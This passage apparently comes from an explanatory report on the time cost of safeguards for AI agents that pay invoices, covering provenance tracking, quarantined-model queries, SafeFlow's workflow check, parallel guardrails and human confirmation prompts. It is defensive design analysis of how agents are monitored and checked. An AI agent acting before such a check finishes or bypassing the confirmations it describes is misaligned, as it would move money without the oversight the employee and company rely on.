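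Provenance tracking has no row in the table because code can combine and check labels in well under a millisecond for a job this small. Its delay comes from extra model calls. If the agents had to ask a quarantined model three questions about the invoice, the job would take another six seconds. A more thorough check of the whole workflow can also take much longer than half a second. SafeFlow's check added an average of 8.8 seconds in its tests on harmful workflows.

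Developers can sometimes hide the delay of a model-based check by running it in parallel with the agent, which OpenAI's guardrails allow. In this example, that would save at most a second. The check still has to finish before the bank call, or the agent could send the money before the result arrives.

The 15 seconds is the least certain number in the budget. People in the simulated day of errands, who were already at the screen, took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, two confirmations would take less time than the model calls. But if the employee is at lunch and answers an hour later, the rest of the job accounts for less than 1% of the total time. The framework can work on other invoices in the meantime, so a slow answer delays only that payment.

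Asking for confirmation less often therefore helps most. Two confirmations on each of 100 invoices would take an employee 50 minutes. Suppose instead that the framework asked once, and only when an account or amount didn't match company records. If that happened on five of the 100 invoices, answering the prompts would take 75 seconds. The employee could spend several minutes on each one and still finish in less than 50 minutes.
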